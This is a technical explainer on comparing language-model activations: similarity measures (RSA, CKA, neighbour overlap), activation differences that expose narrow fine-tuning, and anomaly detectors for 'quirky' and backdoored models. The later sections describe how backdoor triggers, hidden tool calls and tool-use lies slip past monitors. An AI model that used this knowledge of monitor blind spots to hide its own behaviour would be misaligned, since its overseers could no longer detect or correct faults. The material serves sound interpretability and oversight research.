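The researcher runs the same inputs through both models, computes the distance between every pair of activations within each model, and correlates the two lists of distances. Take four sentences:

- A: "the cat slept"
- B: "the kitten slept"
- C: "the bank raised its rates"
- D: "the bank cut its rates"

Suppose the first model has width 2 and gives them the activations (0, 0), (1, 0), (4, 3) and (4, 5). The second has width 3 and gives (0, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0), (2, 6, 3) and (2, 6, 0). Each model then has six distances:

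| Pair | First model | Rank | Second model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.00 | 1 | 2.00 | 1 |
| C and D | 2.00 | 2 | 3.00 | 2 |
| B and C | 4.24 | 3 | 6.71 | 5 |
| A and C | 5.00 | 4 | 7.00 | 6 |
| B and D | 5.83 | 5 | 6.00 | 3 |
| A and D | 6.40 | 6 | 6.32 | 4 |

RSA commonly uses Spearman's rank correlation. With m pairs, it is

RSA = 1 − 6 Σ (difference in ranks)² / (m(m² − 1))

which gives 1 − (6 × 16)/210 = 0.54. Both models put the two animal sentences together and the two bank sentences together, but they disagree about which bank sentence is further from the animals.

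A score of 0.54 means little with so few sentences. There are 24 ways to match the second model's sentences to the first's, and six of them give a score of at least 0.54. Swapping C and D in the second model gives a perfect score of 1.

More inputs help, but less than they would if the pairs were independent. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs, but each input appears in 99 of them, so one odd sentence can distort 99 distances. A standard significance test that assumes independence would count a correlation of 0.03 as significant. A better test shuffles whole inputs, as in the 24 rearrangements above, and measures how often a shuffled table correlates as strongly as the real one. If the inputs come in groups, such as five paraphrases of each question, the shuffling has to keep each group together.

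The second table can also come from a source other than a language model. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares models with brain recordings, and *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compares hidden states with the words that models associate with each other in their answers. The latter samples 500,000 word pairs instead of using every pair in its vocabulary.

### Centred kernel alignment

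Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2019, works from inner products. Let X hold one model's activations, with one row per input, and Y the other's. After subtracting the mean from every column,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The score runs from 0 to 1, and X and Y may have different numbers of columns. Rotating either model's activations, or multiplying them all by a constant, leaves it unchanged, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out. Other linear maps generally change it.

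On the four sentences, CKA is 0.92 and RSA is 0.54. CKA is higher because it gives the most weight to large differences between inputs, and both models show the largest one here, between the sentences about animals and those about banks. A third measure, neighbour overlap, finds each input's k nearest neighbours in each model and computes the share common to both. With k = 1 the overlap is 1, the maximum, because every sentence has the same nearest neighbour in both models. How similar the models appear therefore depends heavily on the measure.

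### The claim that models converge

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, then measured how much each item's 10 nearest neighbours overlapped between the two models at the best-matching pair of layers. Stronger language models had more overlap with the vision models.

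The scores were low in absolute terms. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.135 between the language model OpenLLaMA 3B and the vision model DINOv2 on these inputs, where chance is about 0.01. The argument rested on the upward trend, and researchers have since mostly asked whether that trend comes from the models or from the measurement. In 2025 Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found that alignment also depends on how much information the two kinds of data share.

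### Few inputs and many dimensions

CKA can be high for activations that have nothing to do with each other. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give its average over random pairings of n inputs:

chance CKA = √(P₁P₂) / (n − 1)

P is each model's participation ratio, which measures how many directions carry substantial variance. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the activations' principal directions, P = (Σλ)² / Σλ². P is 1 when one direction has all the variance, and 20 when 20 directions share it equally.

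For noise spread evenly over all d dimensions of two models of width d, the chance score is about d/(n + d). The table shows this score for d = 8,192 and the chance score when P is 20 in both models.

| Inputs | CKA, noise in every dimension | CKA, P = 20 | Neighbour overlap, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.08 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

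Real activations fall between the two CKA columns, so a CKA of 0.3 on 100 prompts could be strong evidence of similarity or no evidence at all. The chance level of neighbour overlap depends only on k and n. RSA also avoids this bias. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, its score on unrelated noise stayed near zero at every width.

Much of the inflation comes from each input's inner product with itself, which is large and positive in both models whatever the input means. A debiased version of CKA leaves those terms out. Let K and L be the two n × n tables of inner products with their diagonals set to zero, kᵢ and lᵢ the sums of their rows, and S_K and S_L the sums of all their entries. Then

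H(K, L) = [ Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + S_K S_L / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σ kᵢlᵢ / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

debiased CKA = H(K, L) / √( H(K, K) H(L, L) )

Its average over random pairings is zero, but individual values typically differ from zero by about √(2/(n(n − 3))) for n inputs, which is 0.71 for four inputs and 0.014 for 100. Debiasing therefore makes 100 inputs usable, but the four sentences are still too few.

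### Searching over layers

Picking the best-scoring pair of layers inflates the measured similarity between two models, just as picking the best layer inflates a probe's result. Two models with 80 layers each have 6,400 such pairs. Deeper models have more, so they can look more similar to other models. In simulations with pure noise, Gröger and colleagues found higher maximum scores for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

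Their correction repeats the whole search on shuffled data. They shuffle one model's inputs, using the same order at every layer, and record the highest score over all pairs of layers. After several hundred repetitions they take τ, the score that only 5% of the results exceed, and rescale the real maximum s:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

The recommended minimum is 200 shuffles. The whole analysis runs on saved activations and needs no further reads. On one old graphics card, 200 shuffles of linear CKA took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers, so 6,400 pairs would take about two minutes.

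Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 captioned images. Every pair remained significantly more similar than chance. But the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured with CKA, and from 0.65 to about zero with debiased CKA. With neighbour overlap, it barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but found little evidence of convergence in the overall geometry.

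Shi and colleagues object that calibrating a maximum can remove a trend. Suppose a small model's best layer scores 0.40, a large model's best layer scores 0.50, and chance at both layers is 0.10. Suppose the large model also has another layer with a high participation ratio, where chance is 0.30. The shuffled maximum will tend to come from that layer, so τ is about 0.30 for the large model and 0.10 for the small one. The calibrated score is then 0.29 for the large model and 0.33 for the small one, so the large model now looks less similar.

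Something like this happened in three of the four model families they tested. In LLaMA-1, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. In the fourth family, Pythia, the correlation stayed at about 0.9. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family. The comparison includes only three sizes of LLaMA-1, so neither of its correlations is strong evidence about scale, but the reversal shows how much the result depends on the procedure.

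The objection applies to comparisons between calibrated scores. The shuffling test can still show whether any similarity exists. The findings on debiased CKA are harder to reconcile. Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed its trends by at most 0.06, whereas Gröger and colleagues found that the trend disappeared. The difference may arise because one team measured trends within each model family and the other measured them across all models at once. Anyone comparing models should choose the layer before looking at the scores.

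### A few dominant dimensions

Suppose sentences A and C now end with a full stop, and each model's activation vector has one more entry, which is 100 after a full stop and 0 otherwise. If nothing else changes, RSA rises from 0.54 to 0.89 and CKA from 0.92 to 1.00. The models now seem almost identical because they share one large entry that marks punctuation.

Real models have entries this large, called massive activations, which also mislead users of sparse autoencoders. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while values in the final layers of Llama-3-8B reached only 30 to 40.

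*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) describes three remedies:

- Subtract each entry's mean over many texts and divide by its standard deviation, so that every entry counts equally.
- Remove the few principal directions with the most variance.
- Replace each activation's entries by their ranks before computing similarities.

The effect of standardising depends on the model and the texts. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compared Llama 2's cosine similarities before and after standardising. The correlation was 0.960 on one set of English sentences and 0.650 on another. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) measured how part of speech shapes the final hidden states of three smaller models, and standardising changed its results by at most 0.002. The check needs only saved activations, so it makes sense to report results with and without standardising.

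Preprocessing also affects the evidence in the convergence debate. The original protocol clips extreme values before scaling each activation to unit length. When Shi and colleagues scaled without clipping at the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models, the correlation between model size and chance-corrected CKA fell from 0.70 to −1.00. The correlation between model size and neighbour overlap fell from 0.84 to −0.92, reversing a trend that had remained after calibration.

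Dominant directions are not always artefacts. Koepke and colleagues compared vision and language models on ImageNet photographs with 500-word captions. RSA was 0.75 when they used only the three strongest directions of each model, and 0.55 when they used all of them. Those three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA and seemed to encode broad categories that both kinds of model recognise. Discarding them would have removed most of what the models shared, so researchers should find out what the strongest directions encode before discarding them.

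### Which tokens to average

Different models often split a text into different tokens, so position 7 in one may not correspond to position 7 in another. Researchers therefore usually compare one pooled vector per input. Gröger and colleagues, for example, averaged activations over all tokens of a caption.

Averaging over tokens can create spurious similarity between models when massive activations sit at the first token, a pattern that *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also notes. If the first token has a value of 8,000 in one entry and the other tokens have values near zero there, the average is about 400 over a 20-token prompt and about 200 over a 40-token prompt. Distances between prompts then mostly reflect their lengths, so two unrelated models with this property will appear to agree. Leaving out the first token or using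 prompts of equal length prevents this.

Reading only the last token's activation avoids averaging across tokens, but it makes the result depend more on how the prompt ends. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, tried several options on a small Llama model. Activations grouped most closely by emotion when the researchers asked the model to identify the emotion and then read the last position. Adding a question to the end of the prompt can therefore change the geometry of the activations as well as which vector is read.

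### What vision and language models share

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether neighbour overlap holds with more data. They kept the original 1,024 items as queries but searched for neighbours among up to 15 million captioned images. With k = 10, the overlap between OpenLLaMA and DINOv2 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. With k set to 1% of the collection's size, the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable.

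With 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may be the only ten pictures of vehicles. When there are 15 million, the vision model's neighbours can be cars in the same pose while the language model's are captions about the same make. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to this change of scale, since the ten nearest of 15 million items are much closer than the ten nearest of 1,024. The two accounts are compatible because vision and language models agree on broad categories but much less on finer distinctions.

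*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement extends beyond neighbourhoods. The paper connects all the inputs in each model by the shortest possible network of links, a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that both models share. This overlap also grew with model size after calibration. But a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the shared ones. The new measure therefore mostly repeats neighbour overlap with k = 1, so it is weak evidence for global agreement.

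The distances themselves match less well. You and colleagues weighted each shared neighbour by how closely the two models agreed on its distance. When a 10% mismatch cut the weight by about 60%, the neighbour score fell to 39% of its original value, and the spanning-tree score to 35%. With stricter weighting, the increase with model size also flattened.

The original trend may also be levelling off. Koepke and colleagues evaluated 55 language models and found that recent ones did not follow the trend on four reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, although it partly held on two older language benchmarks. Together, these results support a shared coarse organisation, but not convergence on a single representation. It is still unclear whether global similarity grows with scale.

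Separately trained language models agree with each other much more. On the ImageNet captions, Koepke and colleagues compared how six of them arranged items within a category, and RSA was between 0.94 and 0.98. Shi and colleagues found that copies of Pythia trained from different random starts kept nearly the same neighbour overlap as the data grew from 256 to 16,384 items. Low similarity between two language models on ordinary text would therefore be unusual, and the first things to check would be the choice of layers, pooling and preprocessing. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) stresses that a score describes the chosen data as well as the models.

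### Subtracting a base model from its fine-tuned version

When one model is a fine-tuned copy of another, their activations usually share coordinates, so a researcher can subtract them directly. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues did this for 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, some by them and some by other researchers. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six were trained on harmful advice, six were trained to play a game with a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. The models had 1 to 32 billion parameters.

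The team ran 10,000 unrelated texts through both versions of each model and read the middle layer at the first five positions. For each position j, they averaged the difference:

δⱼ = average of [ h_fine-tuned(j) − h_base(j) ]

Differences that vary from text to text tend to cancel out, which leaves what fine-tuning added to the activations on every text. For the cat-loving model, the tokens decoded from these differences included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the texts had nothing to do with cats. For a model trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

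Reading these activations takes little data. Activations at the first five positions do not depend on later tokens, so five-token prompts are enough. At a width of 8,192, the 100,000 vectors from the two models would take up 1.6 GB, but a user who keeps running totals would need to store only ten vectors, one for each position in each model. If every prompt begins with the same special token, the activation at that position is always the same, so it needs to be read only once per model.

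To measure how informative the differences were, Minder and colleagues gave the results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant GPT-5 had found the broad topic or purpose, and higher grades required details. In some runs GPT-5 could also send prompts to both models.

| What GPT-5 received | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
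|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replies and 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |
| Results from the differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Results from the differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |

### The steps that write activations

These success rates do not show what reading alone can achieve, because GPT-5 also received results from two methods that change activations.

| Step | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Averaging the differences | Reads from both models |
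| Decoding them with the logit lens | The same reads, plus the final normalisation constants and unembedding matrix |
| Patchscope: inserting a difference into a prompt and recording the next token | Writes |
| Steering: adding a difference at every position while the model writes | Writes |

Patchscope produced the cat and finance tokens above. At each model's best position, 20% to 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, and it gave stronger results than the logit lens. Steering made models produce text much like their fine-tuning data, such as a baking manual in reply to an unrelated request. A user with only read access could use neither Patchscope nor steering, and should expect to do worse than 82%.

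As a partial substitute, the user can score a large collection of texts by how far their activations lie along the difference and read the highest-scoring ones, as Goodfire did with its reward-hacking direction. If the base model has open weights, the user could also run Patchscope on a local copy, though a vector from the fine-tuned model might work less well there.

The team also used write access to help explain the traces, replacing the part of each fine-tuned activation along δ with the base model's value. This worsened the predictions of all three models tested on the fine-tuning data, but improved those of two models on ordinary text. Fine-tuning had apparently taught those two models to represent the fine-tuning topic all the time, because every training document was about it.

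If this explanation is right, broader training should leave fainter traces, and it did. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning documents substantially weakened the traces, and with equal amounts of each, GPT-5's average score no longer exceeded 2. The smallest Llama model lost its traces at the one-to-ten ratio, but it also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace, and training on a specialist domain left weaker traces. The method is therefore a good test for narrow fine-tuning, but finding no trace is weak evidence about a model trained on varied data. These results also add to the evidence that models trained to hide a secret are easier to read than models that acquired one in ordinary training.

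Subtraction still worked when the team compared the fine-tuned chat model with the original pretrained model, even though the difference then included all the chat training too. They tested this on five false-fact models in each of two families, and GPT-5 did about as well as before. An auditor who cannot get the exact predecessor of a narrowly fine-tuned model may therefore be able to use the original pretrained model instead.

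### Matched inputs or shared coordinates

Suppose a base model gives a text the activation (3, 1) and its fine-tuned version gives (3, 2). The difference, (0, 1), shows what changed. Suppose a third model computes the same outputs as the fine-tuned one, but all its activations are rotated by 90 degrees, so it gives (−2, 3). Subtracting the base activation gives (−5, 2), which is mostly the effect of the rotation. CKA, and RSA with Euclidean distances, would rate both models as equally similar to the base, because rotation does not change distances or inner products.

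Similarity analysis has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a change that is the same for every input. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation, the distances between activations stay the same, and so do their inner products after centring. RSA and CKA would then both give the maximum score of 1. The traces that Minder and colleagues found are close to this case, so a high similarity score is not evidence that fine-tuning left a model unchanged.

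The two methods also require different data from the models' owners. For similarity analysis, each owner could run the same 1,000 inputs and publish only the table of distances, about 1 MB per layer at two bytes per number. Subtraction needs activations, or at least their averages, from both models at the same layer and position, and companies rarely offer the base version of a closed model. A user can partly make up for this by saving activations on a fixed set of prompts when access begins and running the prompts again later. If the activations differ by more than rounding error, the provider has changed the model or the text around the prompt. If the new version is a fine-tuned copy of the old one, the average difference may show what the fine-tuning was about.

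## Anomaly detection: models trained to make errors in marked contexts

An anomaly detector does not need examples of the behaviour it detects, as probes do, or an earlier version of the model, as activation differences do. Its user collects inputs on which the model works as intended, known as the reference set or trusted set, and records the model's activations on them. The detector then flags any new input whose activations lie too far from these. It might therefore catch faults that nobody has seen before.

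In 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a more ambitious version, mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to flag inputs on which a model reaches its output in an unusual way, even if the output looks fine. For example, a model that normally approves invoices after checking the arithmetic might approve one because of a phrase in the footer. That approval would read the same as any other, but the activations behind it might differ. Activations also differ when an invoice is simply in an unfamiliar language, so a detector has to distinguish a new mechanism from a new kind of input.

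### Distance from the trusted inputs

The standard detector fits a Gaussian distribution to the trusted activations. If they have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the density at a new activation h of width d is

p(h) = exp(−D²/2) / √((2π)^d |Σ|)

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

D is the Mahalanobis distance. Taking logarithms gives

−log p(h) = D²/2 + a constant

so the inputs with the largest D are the ones the Gaussian makes least likely. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) uses this equivalence to study how different layers of a model respond to anomalous sentences.

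Suppose a model has width 2 and the trusted activations are (7, 7), (1, 1), (5, 3) and (3, 5). Their mean is (4, 4). Dividing the sums of squares and products by four gives

Σ = [5, 4; 4, 5]

Σ⁻¹ = (1/9) [5, −4; −4, 5]

Two new activations, (6, 6) and (6, 2), are both at an ordinary distance of 2.83 from the mean. For (6, 6), D² = (20 − 32 + 20)/9 = 0.89, so D = 0.94. For (6, 2), D² = (20 + 32 + 20)/9 = 8, so D = 2.83. D is three times as large for (6, 2) because the trusted activations vary a lot along the diagonal through (1, 1) and (7, 7) but little across it, which makes (6, 2) more unusual than (6, 6).

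### Why width 4,096 needs more than 4,096 inputs

With only (7, 7) and (1, 1) as trusted activations, the covariance matrix would be [9, 9; 9, 9]. Its determinant is zero, so it has no inverse. The two points vary only along the line that joins them, so any activation off that line would be infinitely far away. In general, n inputs can vary in at most n − 1 directions, so a model of width 4,096 needs at least 4,097 trusted inputs.

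The minimum is still far too few for a good estimate. If the activations really are Gaussian, a new and perfectly normal input has a larger average D² than the inputs used for fitting, by a factor of

(n + 1) / (n − d − 2)

| Trusted inputs | Factor at width 4,096 |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | 1.04 |

A threshold based on the fitted inputs' distances would therefore flag almost everything when the fit uses 5,000 or 10,000 inputs. The threshold should come from trusted inputs that were not used in the fit.

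One way to manage with less data is shrinkage, which blends the estimated matrix with a multiple of the identity:

Σ′ = (1 − a) Σ + a m I

Here m is the average variance and a is a number between 0 and 1, which the Ledoit–Wolf method calculates from the data. With a = 0.25, the example becomes Σ′ = [5, 3; 3, 5], and the two distances change from 0.94 and 2.83 to 1 and 2. Another option is to keep only the variances and ignore the correlations. This requires very little data, but both new activations then score 1.26, so the detector can't distinguish them.

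The third option is to use fewer dimensions, which also helps when data are plentiful. With a well-estimated covariance at width 4,096, normal inputs have a D² of about 4,096, with a standard deviation of 91. A fault that moves the activation six standard deviations in one direction adds only 36 to D², well within the normal spread, so the AUC is about 0.61. If the user can first reduce each activation to 32 numbers that preserve this shift, the normal D² is about 32, with a standard deviation of 8, and the AUC rises to about 0.99.

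### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

To test such a detector, researchers need a model that works differently in known cases. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it named Bob. In addition problems, Bob's rule increases the first digit of the sum by one, so 12 + 14 makes 36. In a task about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, his answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never". They made 96 quirky models, one for each combination of twelve tasks and eight base models.

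Their detector reduced the dimensions by using probes:

1. At every layer, train a linear probe to predict the correct answer on Alice's easiest questions.
2. For each input, list the probes' outputs, one number per layer.
3. Fit a Gaussian to the lists from Alice's easiest questions.
4. Score new inputs by their Mahalanobis distance.

The test was to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's, since in practice people can check a model's answers only on questions that are easy enough for them. Logistic regression probes averaged an AUC of 0.94 over 11 tasks and scored above 0.99 on seven. The three lowest scores, from 0.78 to 0.85, came from tasks where the models had barely learned to treat Bob differently.

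These scores may overstate how well the detector recognises a faulty rule. Every trusted prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one the name Bob, so a detector could score well by flagging an unfamiliar name.

### Sixteen names on each side

In 2025, a study from the same research group, EleutherAI, tried to remove this shortcut. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 that called for correct answers and 16 that called for the faulty rule. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 32 names, then divided the data for the detectors as follows:

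| Data | Names | Questions | Model's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 4 Alice-like | Easiest quarter | Correct |
| Test, normal | 12 other Alice-like | Hardest quarter | Correct |
| Test, anomalous | 12 Bob-like | Hardest quarter | Faulty |

Both test groups have new names and harder questions, so a detector can't use either kind of novelty to tell them apart. On Mistral, the extra names improved the Mahalanobis detector only on modular addition and made it much worse on many other tasks. This supports the suspicion that the earlier detector had relied partly on the name.

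The new design is still ambiguous because fine-tuning taught the model to sort the names into two groups, and a detector could pick up the group without detecting a change in how the model works out its answer. The Mahalanobis detector's AUC was 0.828 for Mistral and 0.750 for Llama on questions where both rules give the same answer, slightly higher than on questions where they differ. The detector was therefore not simply responding to wrong answers, but it could have been detecting either the group or a change in how the model works out its answer. Testing a third group of names, which the model had learned to recognise but still answered correctly, would help to distinguish these explanations.

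### Which detectors need gradients

Johnston and colleagues compared many detectors. One, the local outlier factor, compares the density of trusted activations around a new activation with their density around its nearest neighbours, so it needs no covariance matrix. Another counts the sparse-autoencoder features that are active on a new input but were never active on the trusted set.

Attribution detectors use gradients to estimate how much replacing each attention head's output would change the model's preference for "Yes" over "No". Probe-shift detectors estimate how much similar replacements would harm a probe's predictions. Both compare their estimates with those for trusted inputs. The table shows AUCs averaged over the tasks.

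| Detector | Access needed | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, local outlier factor | Reads | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis | Reads | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Count of new SAE features | Reads and a dictionary | Not reported | 0.737 |
| Probe for common misconceptions | Reads and labelled statements | 0.642 | Not reported |
| Change in answer after rephrasing | Outputs only | 0.506 | Not reported |
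| Attribution, local outlier factor | Gradients | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis | Gradients | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | Gradients | 0.852 | 0.737 |

Using only read access would have barely reduced detection performance on Mistral and slightly improved it on Llama. The choice among activation detectors also made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis scores correlated at 0.97 with the local outlier factor and 0.99 with the count of new features, so the three methods were mostly detecting the same differences.

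Gradients added some independent information. The correlation between the activation-based Mahalanobis detector and the attribution-based local outlier factor was only 0.60. On Mistral's sentence-pair task, the attribution detector averaged 0.825 over layers, compared with 0.549 for the activation detector. But simply combining the two kinds of data did not improve overall results.

### Where the detectors failed

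The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the AUCs of the Mahalanobis detector on activations, averaged over layers:

| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.891 | 0.925 |
| Subtraction | 0.899 | 0.907 |
| Multiplication | 0.857 | 0.936 |
| Is the city's population above 30,000? | 0.867 | 0.504 |
| Is the city in the northern hemisphere? | 0.812 | 0.513 |
| Is the review positive? | 0.597 | 0.532 |
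| Does one sentence imply the other? | 0.549 | 0.525 |
| Is the answer to a science question right? | 0.464 | 0.419 |

Combining the scores from all layers helped when those scores contained a signal. On the population task, for example, Mistral's local outlier factor rose from an average of 0.864 to 0.987.

Some of the detectors' scores are low because Llama did not learn to treat the two groups of names differently on the hemisphere, sentence-pair and science tasks, which left little to detect. Llama did learn to do so on the review and city-population tasks, but the detectors still did little better than chance.

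Another problem with the science task was that the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the trusted questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard test questions. Compared with the trusted set, a correct "false" therefore looked more anomalous than an incorrect "true", which may be why both models scored below 0.5. A detector in use could have the same problem whenever the questions people can check differ systematically from those they can't.

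Johnston and colleagues concluded that anomaly detectors may be useful when mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses need better detectors and better tests. The poor results on Llama, the more capable model, are discouraging, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Scoring inputs as they arrive or in a batch

All the detectors above work online, which means they are fitted only on trusted inputs before scoring a new one. An offline detector can also use the whole batch of unlabeled test inputs. Offline detection is enough for reviewing past logs, but stopping a fault the first time it occurs requires online detection.

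The best offline method, quantum entropy, reached an average AUC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama using only activations. It rescales the activations so that the trusted set has variance 1 in every direction, then gives extra weight to the direction in which the test inputs vary most. If half the test inputs are shifted by three standard deviations along one direction, the variance there rises to 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 9 = 3.25, which is easy to detect. If only 1% are shifted, it rises to 1.09, which could be mistaken for noise. So the method works best on faults that are common and similar to each other. Two other offline methods did no better on Mistral than the best online ones.

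### Harmless novelty

A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. If every hard question is further from the trusted set than every easy one, a threshold set on easy questions flags all of Alice's hard questions as well as Bob's, even if Bob's are further away. Mallen and colleagues acknowledged that this could make it difficult to choose a threshold.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured these false alarms in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained a guard model to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, then tested it on seven kinds of misbehaviour absent from its training data, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lies about tool use. They added to the guard model's score the Mahalanobis distance of its final-layer activations from those of safe conversations. To check for false alarms, they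 translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili. All thresholds flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Monitor, based on Gemma 2 9B | Misbehaviour caught | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| The same, with 20 Swahili conversations in the reference set | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The distance was far larger for a change of language than for most of the misbehaviour, so the monitor flagged nearly every Swahili conversation but caught only 8.5% of conversations in which the assistant hid its tool calls and 1.8% of those with insecure code.

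Twenty examples probably made such a difference because safe English conversations vary little in the directions that separate the two languages, so a few Swahili ones greatly increase the variance there. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a harmless message in a new language has the activation (2, 6), which is 2.83 from the trusted set, the same as the suspicious (6, 2). Adding it to the trusted set reduces its distance to 1.57, but also reduces that of (6, 2) to 2.35. Adding unusual but harmless examples can therefore hide a fault that lies along the same direction. In Feng and colleagues' test, however, the share of misbehaviour caught stayed at 44.8%.

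*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes a detector that needs only 200 trusted inputs. It calculates how much the activation at the prompt's last position changes from each layer to the next. At each layer, it measures how far this change is from the changes on trusted inputs, using variances alone. The result is 28 to 48 distances per input, depending on the model, which is few enough to estimate their full covariance matrix with shrinkage.

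The detector was tested on four models with backdoors, which misbehave when a prompt contains a hidden trigger. On two of the models, fewer than 1% of triggered prompts on average led to the planted behaviour without being flagged. However, the detector also flagged 12% to 16% of harmless prompts, so it could at most serve as a first filter.

The method partly detects how out of place a text looks. When the researchers hid malicious code in emails, it flagged every case on all four models. When they hid the code among programming questions, it flagged 43% of cases on Llama 3 8B but still flagged all of them on the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters. The trusted inputs also had to match the setting, because general instructions did not work as a reference set for emails or programming questions.

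### Correlated losses instead of distances

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares how changes to a model's weights affect its responses, instead of measuring distances between activations. The method makes many copies of the model with slightly altered weights, using gradients to keep the copies good at trusted tasks. It records each copy's loss on every trusted input and on the new input. The loss measures how improbable the original model's response has become. If two responses depend on the same mechanism, the same changes to the weights should damage both. The new input's score is therefore the average correlation between its losses and those of the trusted inputs, and a low score indicates an anomaly.

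Suppose a trusted input's losses on four copies are 1, 2, 3 and 4. A new input with losses of 2, 4, 6 and 8 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted input, while one with losses of 5, 1, 1 and 5 has a correlation of 0. The model's response to the second new input apparently depends on different weights than its response to the trusted input.

Keenan and colleagues compared this with a Mahalanobis detector on backdoored language models that give a hostile reply to certain prompts. They scored only inputs on which the models behaved as trained.

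| Trigger and model | Training examples | Mahalanobis AUC | Functional attribution AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker word, Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.999 |
| Marker word, Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Marker word, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.982 |

The marker word was the same throughout training, so the rise from 0.779 to 0.943 must come from what the model learned to do with it. This is good evidence that a Mahalanobis detector can respond to more than an unfamiliar string. The last row is closer to a pure test of mechanism, because a software engineer's biography is no more unusual an input than a dentist's. The Mahalanobis detector performed near chance there. Activation detectors can also fail when a model has been trained to hide the signal, but functional attribution still worked in the study's one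 test of this.

The method also scored 1.0 on quirky addition models, but this does not establish an advantage. Keenan and colleagues used an offline version of the task and held question difficulty constant. Addition was also already easy for activation detectors. The local outlier factor on Llama's activations reached 1.0 even in Johnston and colleagues' harder version.

Functional attribution requires gradients and changes to the weights, so it cannot be used with read-only access. It is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B on one high-end GPU, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation methods on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest a cascade with a fast activation detector as its first stage. But for a fault like the software-engineer trigger, the first stage would miss many cases unless it passed on a large share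 of all traffic.

### What the trusted set has to contain

The studies differ mainly in how they kept the covariance matrix manageable.

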